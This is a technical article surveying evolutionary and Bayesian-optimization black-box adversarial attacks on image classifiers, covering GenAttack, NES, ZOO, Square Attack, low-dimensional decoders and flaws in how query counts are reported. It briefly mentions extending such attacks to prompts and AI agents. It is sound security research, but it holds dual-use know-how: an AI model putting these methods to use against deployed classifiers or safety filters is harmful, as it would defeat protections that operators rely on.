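# Evolutionary and Bayesian-optimization attacks on machine-learning classifiers

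## Attacking a classifier through its outputs alone

Evolutionary attacks and Bayesian-optimization attacks are two families of methods for deliberately making a machine-learning classifier err. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person would still label it correctly. The alteration is called a perturbation. The best-known attacks compute how the classifier's output responds to each input value, which requires the classifier's weights. Evolutionary and Bayesian-optimization attacks need only queries, in which the attacker submits an input, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next input.

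Most of the founding work on these methods dates from 2015 to 2021. Evolutionary search has since spread well beyond images. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers attacks on prompts, retrieved documents and the action sequences of AI agents. The methods are still easiest to analyze on image classifiers, because researchers can measure both the size of a perturbation and the number of queries used to find it.

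### The attack as an optimization problem

Let x be the original input, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For an image there is one number per pixel and color channel. Let y be the correct class, δ the perturbation, and P(k | x) the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, pose the attack as follows:

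maximize f(δ) = max over k ≠ y of log P(k | x + δ) − log P(y | x + δ),

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The quantity f is the margin by which the strongest wrong class leads the correct one. It starts out negative, and once it rises above zero, the classifier has the input wrong and the attack can stop. Because f can change while the predicted label stays the same, a search can use it to rank perturbations that fail. This is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class t, and its margin is log P(t | x + δ) minus the largest log-probability among all other classes. Many papers flip the sign and minimize the result, which they call a margin loss.

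In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class. The logarithm reduces that dominance without changing the order of the classes.

The constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε stands in for "a person would still label it correctly". Three versions of it recur. An L∞ limit caps the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a large change in one place has to be paid for elsewhere. An L0 limit caps how many values or pixels change at all, and leaves the size of each change free. The numbers do not translate into one another. A common L∞ limit is 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On a 299 × 299 color image, a perturbation that uses this allowance everywhere has a Euclidean length of roughly 26, whereas Andriushchenko,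 Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, set their L2 limit for ImageNet classifiers at 5. (ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, usually in 1,000 classes.)

Some attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Attacks that use only predicted labels usually take this approach, starting from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moving it toward the original. Their results are perturbation sizes, which are hard to compare with success rates under a fixed limit.

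### What the attacker sees

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability or score of every class. In a label-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how an attack's success rate and query count change when the classifier returns less information. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 × 299 images, with an L∞ limit of 0.05. With all the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample,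 at a median of 2.7 million queries. Most of that last increase arose because the label-only version estimated a score for each candidate by querying 50 noisy copies and checking how often the classifier still returned the target class. Other label-only attacks soon needed far fewer queries. *Guessing Smart*, from the same year, reports 85% targeted success within 15,000 queries, under an L2 limit.

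Commercial services usually return scores for only the few top classes, rather than scores for every class or a label alone. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks and found only one designed for that case. They built a second, which outperformed the first but usually did worse than an existing attack that uses only labels. This suggests that neither attack makes good use of the extra scores.

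### Following a gradient, and estimating one

The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent, is the yardstick for everything else. The gradient of f lists, for each input value, how fast the margin rises as that value rises. For small changes the total gain is close to the sum of each change times its gradient entry. Under an L∞ limit every value can move independently, so the best move for this approximation is to push each value in the direction of its gradient's sign. The approximation gets worse with distance, so the attack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient g each time:

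x′ ← clip(x′ + η · sign(g)).

Here x′ is the current altered image, η is the step size, and clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of its allowed range. The method is called descent because its usual form minimizes a loss. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran 20 such steps against Inception-v3 and fooled it on 99.9% of images.

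An attacker without the weights can try to estimate g from queries. ZOO, an attack by Chen and colleagues, does this one coordinate at a time. It queries the classifier once with input value i raised by a tiny amount h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two results by 2h.

gᵢ ≈ [f(x′ + h·eᵢ) − f(x′ − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Each entry costs two queries. An Inception-v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient costs 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries, and projected gradient descent wants a new gradient at every step. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image service in 2018. At that rate a single gradient comes to about $1,290.

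ZOO reduces the number of queries by never computing the full gradient. At each step, it estimates the gradient entries for a batch of 128 coordinates and updates only those. It also searches over a low-resolution perturbation that it enlarges to image size. It still needed many queries, and later attacks used it as a baseline. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported that their genetic algorithm, GenAttack, needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3.

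Random directions are a cheaper probe than coordinates. Natural evolution strategies, or NES, which Ilyas and colleagues brought to this problem, add Gaussian noise to the whole image at once. In the form that *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives, the estimate is

g ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σᵢ [f(x′ + σuᵢ) − f(x′ − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where u₁ to uₙ are random noise vectors and σ sets their scale. Each bracket measures how much the margin changes along one random direction. Directions that raise it enter the sum with a large positive weight, directions that lower it enter reversed, and directions that do nothing nearly drop out. Strictly, NES estimates the gradient of the margin averaged over a small cloud of noise around x′. The mirrored pairs reduce the variance of the estimate, since whatever the two queries have in common cancels.

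Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, in 25 mirrored pairs, for each gradient estimate in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Such an estimate is very rough, but a step that uses only the gradient's signs does not need an accurate one, and the attacker can take many steps. The median of 11,550 queries is enough for 231 steps, and the queries needed for one full coordinate gradient would be enough for more than 10,000. The roughness matters when queries are limited. In the comparison by Moon and colleagues, NES fooled Inception-v3 on 80.3% of images within 10,000 queries, while projected gradient descent reached 99.9% under the same limit.

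NES belongs to the same family of evolution strategies as CMA-ES, but here it is a gradient attack with an estimated gradient, as Ilyas and colleagues describe it. It therefore shares a weakness of gradient attacks. If the classifier includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding the input to fewer color levels, small changes to the input can give little or no useful signal. Methods that never estimate a slope are less exposed to this problem, which was one of the early arguments for them.

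### Propose, query, update

Query-based attacks share a loop. They choose a starting point, query it, generate a new perturbation from the answer, check whether to accept it, and repeat until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 of these attacks in a single code base and fit them all to this outline. The attacks differ mainly in how much of the query history they use to generate the next perturbation.

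Random search keeps only one perturbation, the best found so far. At each step, it proposes a random change to that perturbation and keeps the change if it reduces the classifier's margin. The Square Attack is a random search that uses square patches as its changes.

A genetic algorithm such as GenAttack maintains a population of perturbations, each with a fitness, which is the number the method tries to improve (here a quantity closely related to the margin). To make the next generation, it selects pairs of parents at random, favoring fitter members. It builds each child by taking every input value from one parent or the other, adding a little random noise, and clipping the result to stay within the limit. The fittest member carries over unchanged. The population retains some information from past queries because features that helped become common. However, the algorithm keeps no record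 of the members it discards, so it may query a point near one that failed before.

Bayesian optimization uses the results of all earlier queries to choose the next one. It fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to the perturbations tried so far and their margins. For any untried perturbation, the model gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty. An acquisition function combines these into a measure of how worthwhile a query would be, and the attacker queries the perturbation that scores highest, then refits the model. A failed query still helps, because it lowers the prediction for nearby perturbations. The method requires computation between queries and, more seriously, depends on the search space having few dimensions. Shukla and colleagues call it practically infeasible on 268,203 values and run it on perturbations of at most a few hundred or a thousand numbers, which they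 then enlarge.

Here, a surrogate model is a statistical model of the attack objective. Many papers also use "surrogate" for a substitute network, a classifier that the attacker trains or downloads to stand in for the attacked one. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the strongest score-based attacks, most of them from 2022 onward, combine queries with gradients from substitute networks. The Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods, which don't use substitute networks.

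### How to score an attack, and a trap

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists three measures of an attack: how often it succeeds, how many queries it takes, and how large the perturbation is. Most papers fix a size limit and a query budget, commonly 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and report the success rate and the number of queries used. The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the budget. However, papers don't all define success the same way. *Back in Black* (2021) separates three conditions that a paper may or may not enforce: a wrong label, a query budget and a size limit.

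Query counts are easy to misread because papers usually compute the success rate over all attacked images but the average or median number of queries over only the successes. If an attack fails on every difficult image, its average covers only the easier ones.

In an invented example, two attacks are each tried on 100 images, 40 easy and 60 hard, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The weaker attack fools the classifier on all the easy images, using 300 queries for each, and on none of the hard ones. The stronger attack needs only 100 queries for each easy image, and it also fools the classifier on 50 of the hard ones, using 2,000 queries for each.

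| | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Median queries, successes only | 300 | 2,000 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 300 | 1,156 |
| Median queries, images where both succeed | 300 | 100 |
| Median queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The stronger attack succeeds more than twice as often as the other and is three times as fast wherever the two can be compared directly, but its median over successful attacks is nearly seven times worse.

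In the evaluation by Andriushchenko and colleagues, under an L2 limit on Inception-v3, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and the Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images, compared with 7.1% for the Square Attack. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack averaged 352.

Researchers correct for this in several ways. Some recompute the counts on images where a common baseline succeeds, as Moon and colleagues did with NES, and *Prior Convictions* (2018) before them. This is fairer, though it keeps only images easy enough for the baseline. Others count each failure as using the full query budget, as in the supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The median then equals the budget for any attack that succeeds less than half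 the time. A curve of success rate against queries is probably the most informative option. *Guessing Smart* (2018) gives success rates at six budgets from 500 to 15,000 queries, and *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) compares average queries at equal success rates. When a paper reports only a median over successes, readers need the success rate to interpret it.

### Different examples, or the same ones at another price

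If two attacks succeed on the same images under the same size limit and differ only in how many queries they use, the better optimizer is the one that uses fewer. An evolutionary population or a Bayesian surrogate model would matter more if it found adversarial examples that other methods miss. These might involve classifiers with misleading gradients, inputs that have no gradient, or forms of perturbation that gradient attacks don't search.

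The two possibilities are hard to tell apart because a published attack combines several design choices. An attack that gives every pixel in a block the same change can only find blocky perturbations, whichever optimizer it uses, and its low query count may come from the blocks. Likewise, success against a classifier with misleading gradients may show only that it helps to avoid gradients, which plain random search also does. Each method therefore has to be tested for whether it finds different adversarial examples or mainly trades queries against strength, and for whether its results come from the population or surrogate model rather than from another design choice.

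## Reducing the number of values to search

An attack can search over a short vector z instead of every value in the image. A fixed rule, called the decoder, turns z into a full-size perturbation δ. For each query, the optimizer proposes a z, and the attack decodes it, clips the resulting δ to the size limit, and adds it to the image. The classifier still receives a full-size image, but the optimizer works only with z and the margin returned for it.

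Shukla and colleagues considered ten grids for their 2019 Bayesian-optimization attack on ImageNet classifiers, ranging from 48 to 972 values. The largest had 18 × 18 values for each of the three color channels, with each value controlling a block about 17 pixels wide. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 values, 276 times as many.

Researchers mostly develop gradient-free optimizers on relatively small problems. The standard test suites stop at 1,000 dimensions even in their large-scale versions, as Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) note in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. In *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, Royer (2026) gives the example of BOBYQA, a general-purpose solver that fits a model to the objective and is typically used on up to a few hundred variables. Even the 32 ×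 32 color photographs in CIFAR-10, a common small test set, have 3,072 values each.

Searching the full space is still possible. Zarzecki and Arabas let several evolutionary algorithms change every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, and most of the algorithms fooled the classifier on a majority of images at L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. But those limits are two to four times the 0.05 common in ImageNet work, and each run could use up to 250,000 queries (500 generations of 500 perturbations).

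### How the decoders work

In the formulas below, s is the width of the image in pixels and n is the width of the grid. Each color channel has its own grid.

Tiling gives every pixel in a square block the same change. Nearest-neighbor enlargement extends this to grids that don't divide the image evenly, by copying to each pixel the grid value that covers it:

δ[i, j] = z[⌊i·n/s⌋, ⌊j·n/s⌋],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The result is a mosaic with sharp edges. Bilinear enlargement blends neighboring grid values instead. If a pixel lies a fraction a of the way from grid row p to row p + 1, and a fraction b of the way from column q to column q + 1, then

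δ[i, j] = (1 − a)(1 − b)·z[p, q] + a(1 − b)·z[p + 1, q] + (1 − a)b·z[p, q + 1] + ab·z[p + 1, q + 1].

Fourier decoders build the perturbation out of waves. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, use the discrete cosine transform, which is also the basis of JPEG compression:

δ[i, j] = Σᵤ Σᵥ Nᵤ Nᵥ · z[u, v] · cos(π(i + ½)u/s) · cos(π(j + ½)v/s).

The frequencies u and v are the numbers of half-waves that fit across the image in each direction, and both run from 0 up to, but not including, r·s. The scaling factor N is √(1/s) for a frequency of zero and √(2/s) otherwise. The ratio r, between 0 and 1, sets how fine the waves can be. At r = 1, the sum can express any perturbation. At r = 1/8, a 224 × 224 image needs only 28 × 28 coefficients per channel, or 2,352 in all instead of 150,528.

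Two further encodings leave the length of the vector alone and deal with the L∞ limit. An attack can combine either with tiling. The first allows each value only two settings:

δᵢ ∈ {−ε, +ε}.

Such a perturbation is a corner of the box that the L∞ limit defines. Searching only corners makes sense because a corner maximizes the linear approximation to the gain in margin, Σ gᵢδᵢ, which is also why projected gradient descent uses only the gradient's signs. With 972 tiles there are 2⁹⁷², or about 10²⁹³, corners, which is far too many to list, but each unknown is now a single bit. An optimizer that needs continuous variables can search over real values of z and use only their signs, although most small changes to z then have no effect on the image.

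The second encoding is a change of variables:

δᵢ = ε · tanh(zᵢ).

The function tanh maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1, so the optimizer can propose any z and the perturbation stays within the limit. This suits methods such as CMA-ES, which draw candidates from an unbounded Gaussian distribution. However, tanh flattens near the corners. Since tanh(3) is already 0.995, doubling z from 3 to 6 changes the pixel by less than 1% of ε. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) uses both encodings together with tiling. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) gives the tanh form as an alternative to clipping. Under either encoding, the attack must still keep the altered image's pixel values between 0 and 1.

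An attacker can also train a decoder. AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO, searches the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink images and restore them. Zarzecki and Arabas credit this with a 93% cut in ZOO's queries. Part of the saving may come from allowing larger perturbations. Guo and colleagues compared AutoZOOM's published results for targeted attacks with those of their own low-frequency attack. AutoZOOM used fewer queries on average (13,525 against 17,558), but its perturbations were larger, with an average Euclidean length of 26.7 against 6.9. Training a decoder may also not be worthwhile. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits, Shukla and colleagues compared three kinds of enlargement with two trained decoders. Nearest-neighbor enlargement, which needs no training data, did about as well as the better of the two decoders.

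### Matching the decoder to the size limit

If a decoder preserves a norm, every z within the limit gives a legal perturbation, so the attack can enforce the limit on z directly. Otherwise the attack has to clip or shrink δ after decoding, and the optimizer records a margin for the z it proposed although the classifier received an altered perturbation. Clipping can also put sharp edges back into a smooth perturbation. For an 18 × 18 grid and a 299 × 299 image, the decoders behave as follows.

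| Decoder | Largest change (L∞) | Euclidean length (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling | Same as in z | About 16.6 times that of z |
| Bilinear enlargement | No larger than in z | Depends on z |
| Low-frequency cosines | Depends on z | Same as in z |
| Tiled corners | Always ε | Always about 518ε |
| Tiled tanh | Always below ε | Depends on z |

Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether the better decoder depends on how the perturbation is limited. They attacked ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, using only its predicted labels and searching 972 values with at most 1,000 queries per image. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, nearest-neighbor enlargement succeeded on 67.5% of images and the Fourier decoder on 59.2%. Under an L2 limit of 20, the Fourier decoder did better, succeeding on 66.7% of images compared with 59.5% for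 nearest-neighbor enlargement.

They suggest that each decoder works better under the norm it preserves. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because tiling multiplies the Euclidean length by a nearly constant factor, which an attack can allow for in advance. The shape of the perturbation probably matters too. Under an L∞ limit, a mosaic can change every pixel by the full amount allowed. A single two-dimensional cosine pattern reaches the limit only at its peaks, and its root-mean-square change is half as large. Under an L2 limit, spreading the change evenly has no such advantage, and a mosaic's sharp edges use some of the allowed length on high frequencies, which seem to harm the classifier less.

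### Why smooth perturbations work

Searching fewer values helps only if the remaining perturbations can still raise the margin. Smooth perturbations can, partly because neighboring values of the gradient tend to be similar. Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry measured this similarity in *Prior Convictions*. For 5,000 ImageNet images, they replaced each k × k block of the true gradient with its average and compared the result with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine similarity stayed relatively high even when the blocks were large.

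A short calculation shows how high it has to be. Averaging over blocks keeps the part of the gradient that a tiled perturbation can follow and removes the rest. The cosine similarity, here written ρ, is therefore the fraction of the gradient's length that survives. If neighboring values were unrelated, ρ would be about 1/k, because averaging k² independent values leaves about 1/k² of the squared length. Now add random noise of ±ε to the image. The margin changes by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, which is positive for some patterns and negative for others. Its typical size is

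- ε‖g‖ if every pixel gets its own random sign;
- ε‖g‖ · kρ if every k × k tile gets its own random sign.

Tiling thus multiplies the typical effect of noise by kρ. *Prior Convictions* uses 6 × 6 tiles, so k = 6. For a hypothetical ρ of 1/2, tiled noise would typically move the margin three times as far as pixel noise under the same limit. At ρ = 1/6, tiling would gain nothing.

A coarse perturbation also does not need to follow the gradient closely. In another experiment, Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry gave a random 20% of the values their correct gradient sign and the rest a random sign, then took one step of size 0.05. Under the linear approximation, such a step achieves on average only a fifth of the gain of a step with every sign correct, yet it fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images.

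The same paper also tests tiling in a complete attack, the "bandit" attack, which carries an estimate of the gradient from one step to the next. On Inception-v3 under an L∞ limit, with at most 10,000 queries per image, tiling that estimate reduced failures from 11.6% to 4.6%. On the images where NES also succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,214 to 703.

Guo and colleagues give a different argument for smooth perturbations. JPEG compression works because most of the information that identifies a photograph's content is in its low frequencies, and they reason that networks trained on photographs plausibly rely on the same frequencies. To test this, they added random noise of a fixed Euclidean length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how many ResNet-50 misclassified. Noise with r near 1/8, which has 1/64 as many dimensions as the full space, caused the most misclassifications,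 and noise from the full space caused the fewest.

That experiment changes both the number of dimensions and the smoothness of the noise. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker separated the two in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) by restricting gradient attacks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Guo and colleagues summarize the outcome by saying that perturbing only high frequencies does not bring the same benefit. This is expected from the calculation above. A randomly chosen subspace with m of the d dimensions keeps on average m/d of the gradient's squared length, which is just enough for random noise to work as well as it does in the full space. To improve on that, the subspace has to contain more than m/d of the gradient's squared length, and the low frequencies apparently do.

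Guo and colleagues then used low-frequency noise in two existing attacks. In targeted NES attacks on ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, while the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. In the boundary attack, a label-only method that looks for the smallest perturbation, the median fell from 4,020 to 1,128. But they also fixed a step size that the original boundary attack keeps adjusting, which they say halved the number of queries. The low-frequency noise itself therefore seems to roughly halve the number of queries in both attacks.

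Searching only low frequencies also let the boundary attack beat defenses that had stopped the original version. Guo and colleagues placed either JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits of color depth in front of the classifier. The original attack made no progress against either defense, while the low-frequency version brought the average squared change down to about 0.001, the threshold for success, within 30,000 queries. Compression removes mostly fine detail, so it leaves a smooth perturbation largely intact. Both versions used the same kind of random walk, so the improvement came from the search space.

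### A single random pattern

Meunier and colleagues took the idea to its limit by removing the search. They drew one random pattern of tiles, each set to +ε or −ε, and added it to ImageNet images. They describe the share of images that the networks misclassified at ε = 0.05 as "quite high". Inception-v3 was the hardest to fool. The best number of tiles was the same for every network they tested. The existence of a best number fits the calculation above, because larger tiles increase k but reduce ρ, since a large tile covers parts of the image where the gradient points in opposite directions.

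This affects how to interpret the very low query counts of tiled attacks. On VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, the evolutionary attack of Meunier and colleagues had a median of 2 queries with 30 tiles. One query gives an optimizer almost no information, so evolution contributed little or nothing to half of those successes. Plain random search in the same paper succeeded on about 38% of images, with a median of 5 or 6 queries. If a few random patterns fool the classifier on many images, the median mainly measures the classifier's sensitivity to tiled noise. The optimizer's benefit can be measured only on images that the classifier still labels correctly when random patterns are added. The same is true of the Square Attack, which also builds its perturbations from blocks.

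### What a small space leaves out

A decoder can produce only some perturbations, and for a given image there may be no adversarial one among them within the size limit. Guo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they restricted a white-box attack to low frequencies. That attack uses the gradient, so when it fails, the cause is probably the restricted space rather than a shortage of queries. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The lengths below are converted from the average squared changes that they report for 224 × 224 images.

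| Values searched | Success rate | Typical Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

The perturbations grow before the success rate falls. With 2,352 values, the attack still succeeds on every image, but the perturbation is 1.6 times as long. An attack with a fixed size limit would therefore start to fail at a higher number of values. At 588 values, the typical length is close to the L2 limit of 5 used in the Square Attack's evaluation. The length drops slightly in the last row, probably because the attack fails on the most difficult images, which are then left out of the average.

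When an attacker has only queries, the search space can also be too large for the optimizer. In their 2019 paper, Shukla and colleagues ran Bayesian optimization on 1,000 MNIST images with an L∞ limit of 0.2 and varied the grid from 9 values to all 784. The attack did worse at both extremes than with grid sizes in between. The 784-value space contains every possible perturbation, so the optimizer must have failed to find the adversarial ones. With 9 values, each tile covers about a ninth of the digit, and the space may contain no adversarial perturbation. The best size presumably increases with a larger query budget or a better optimizer.

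It also depends on the classifier and the image. For ImageNet, Shukla and colleagues compared one 31 × 31 grid shared by all three color channels (961 values) with a separate 18 × 18 grid for each channel (972 values). Separate grids worked much better on ResNet-50 and VGG16, but the two performed about equally well on Inception-v3. They chose the size in advance, using a small set of other images.

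An attack can instead adjust the number of values to search as it runs. The low-frequency boundary attack starts several runs for each of four values of r and repeatedly drops the less successful half of the runs. Guo and colleagues found this useful because runs with high values of r progressed quickly at first and then stalled, while those with low values were slower but eventually reached small perturbations. Royer describes a version of BOBYQA for adversarial attacks that searches random subsets of the variables and uses a hierarchy of grids. Some later Bayesian attacks learn the dimension from the query results.

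Smooth perturbations have another drawback, which the usual size limits do not capture. According to *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people can easily see low-frequency perturbations even when the norm is small. Guo and colleagues call their low-frequency perturbations imperceptible, so the two papers disagree at least about where visibility begins. If the first paper is right, comparing a tiled or low-frequency attack with a pixel-level one at the same ε unfairly favors the smooth attack, because its changes are easier to see.

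## Genetic algorithms against image classifiers

Dong and colleagues credit GenAttack and the one-pixel attack with the formulation that many later evolutionary attacks use. GenAttack is a score-based attack that targets a class t under an L∞ limit of ε.

### How GenAttack works

The attack starts with a population of N altered copies of the image. In each copy, it adds a different random number between −ε and ε to every value. It then repeats these steps:

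1. Query the classifier with each new member and compute the member's fitness.
2. Stop if the classifier assigns the fittest member to class t.
3. Carry the fittest member over unchanged, which is known as elitism.
4. For each of the N − 1 children, draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(F/τ), where F is fitness and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is softmax selection. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the fittest members.
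5. Build the child by taking each value from one parent or the other, with the odds favoring the fitter parent.
6. Mutate the child. With probability q, each value receives random noise between −αε and αε.
7. Clip any value that is more than ε from the original.

The fitness is

F(x′) = log P(t | x′) − log Σ P(k | x′), summing over all classes k ≠ t.

If the target class has probability p, this equals log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the target. It is negative whenever p is below one half, as p is for most or all of a typical targeted attack. Alzantot and colleagues found this more efficient than using the target's score alone, because it also rewards a lower probability for the other classes.

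This example uses an invented image with four values, a population of three, ε = 0.05 and τ = 1. The table gives the perturbations in hundredths, so each entry must stay between −5 and +5. The correct class still has the highest probability for all three members.

| Member | Perturbation | P(t) | Fitness | Chance of selection in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4, −2, +1, −5 | 0.27 | −1 | 67% |
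| B | −3, +5, +2, −1 | 0.12 | −2 | 24% |
| C | +2, +1, −4, +3 | 0.05 | −3 | 9% |

Member A survives unchanged. Suppose the draws for the first child select A and C, and the child takes its third value from C and the rest from A, giving +4, −2, −4, −5. With α = 0.4, a mutation can change a value by up to 2 hundredths. Suppose it adds 1 to the second value and subtracts 1.5 from the fourth. The child is then +4, −1, −4, −6.5, and clipping raises the last value to −5.

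For the second child, both draws produce A, which happens 44% of the time. Crossover then has no effect, so the child differs from A only by its mutations. The next generation consists of A and the two children. Evaluating it takes two queries, because the attack has already measured A's fitness.

For ImageNet classifiers, Alzantot and colleagues reduce both mutation settings when the search stalls:

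q = max(0.1, 0.5 · 0.9ᶜ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 · 0.9ᶜ).

Here c is the number of plateaus so far, and a plateau is 100 consecutive generations without an improvement in the best fitness. Frequent, large mutations give fast progress at first but can later leave the search stuck. In their tests, this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed mutation rate they tried. The decay is slow, however, and the mutation probability reaches its minimum only after 16 plateaus, which take at least 8,000 queries with a population of six.

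### An error in the printed crossover rule

According to the paper, a child takes each value from its first parent with probability

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂).

This works if both fitnesses are positive. For members A and C in the example, it gives −1 / (−1 − 3) = 25%, so the child would take three quarters of its values from the less fit parent. If the fitnesses have opposite signs, the result is not a probability. For example, fitnesses of 1 and −0.5 give p = 2.

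The code that Alzantot and colleagues released uses a different rule. It replaces the two fitnesses with the parents' selection probabilities, which are always positive. The formula then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp((F₂ − F₁)/τ)),

which gives A 88% of the child's values at τ = 1. The error therefore appears to be in the paper's description, and the published results probably don't suffer from it. A program written from the paper alone would have the crossover backward, although selection and elitism would still favor fitter members.

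The released code differs from the paper in two other ways. It adds starting noise to only a random fraction of the values, and it clips the altered image rather than the stored perturbation. A stored value can therefore drift well past ε, and the classifier then receives the maximum change for that value until enough mutations bring it back within ε.

Reimplementations introduce more differences. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019) uses the correct crossover weights, but it computes fitness as the target class's score minus the sum of the other classes' scores, without taking logarithms. After the first generation, it clips images only to the valid range of pixel values, so its perturbations can exceed the L∞ limit. The results of a comparison with "GenAttack" may therefore depend on which version the researchers ran.

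### Targeted results

Alzantot and colleagues gave each image a random target class and used a population of six. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a million on ImageNet. The medians cover only successful attacks.

| Classifier and attack | L∞ limit | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GenAttack | 0.30 | 100% | 996 |
| MNIST, ZOO | 0.30 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
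| CIFAR-10, GenAttack | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 0.05 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| Inception-v3, GenAttack | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Inception-v3, GenAttack without its two additions | 0.05 | 100% | 97,493 |
| Inception-v3, ZOO | 0.05 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The limits match the average largest change in ZOO's successful examples. If anything, the comparison on Inception-v3 favors ZOO, because ZOO's median covers only the 18% of images on which it succeeded. But ZOO is an easy baseline to beat because it works coordinate by coordinate. These results show that a genetic algorithm needs far fewer queries than that procedure, but they provide little evidence about whether it is a good optimizer.

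NES is a better test of GenAttack. Alzantot and colleagues report that NES needed a median of 14,737 queries on Inception-v3 under the same L∞ limit, and GenAttack needed 25% fewer. However, Ilyas and colleagues had measured a median of 11,550 for their own NES attack on the same classifier at the same limit. The gap between the two NES figures is nearly as large as the gap between NES and GenAttack, so GenAttack's advantage could come largely from the choice of images, targets or settings.

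NES searched every input value, while GenAttack searched a 96 × 96 perturbation with three color channels, or 27,648 values, and enlarged it by bilinear interpolation. When GenAttack searched every pixel, it needed 97,493 queries, 6.6 times as many as NES.

That figure comes from the paper's only ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to measure their effect. It removes bilinear enlargement and the adaptive mutation settings together, so the ninefold increase in queries can't be assigned to either one. The ablation may also have used a much lower mutation probability, since the commands published with the code set the fixed value to 0.005, whereas the adaptive version never goes below 0.10. Part of the increase may come from a poorly chosen fixed rate. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, low-frequency noise only roughly halved the number of queries for NES, which also makes it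 doubtful that the smaller search space explains the whole difference.

### Why the population is so small

Alzantot and colleagues varied the population size on 20 images. Larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries, and they call six a reasonable compromise between generations and queries. The README for the released code uses a population of four on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

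A simple model explains the trade-off. Suppose each child's fitness differs from the best member's by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero, and only the best member matters for the next generation. Small random changes to an image behave roughly like this when the classifier's response is nearly linear. The expected improvement per generation, in standard deviations of that amount, is as follows.

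| Children per generation | Improvement per generation | Improvement per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.04 |

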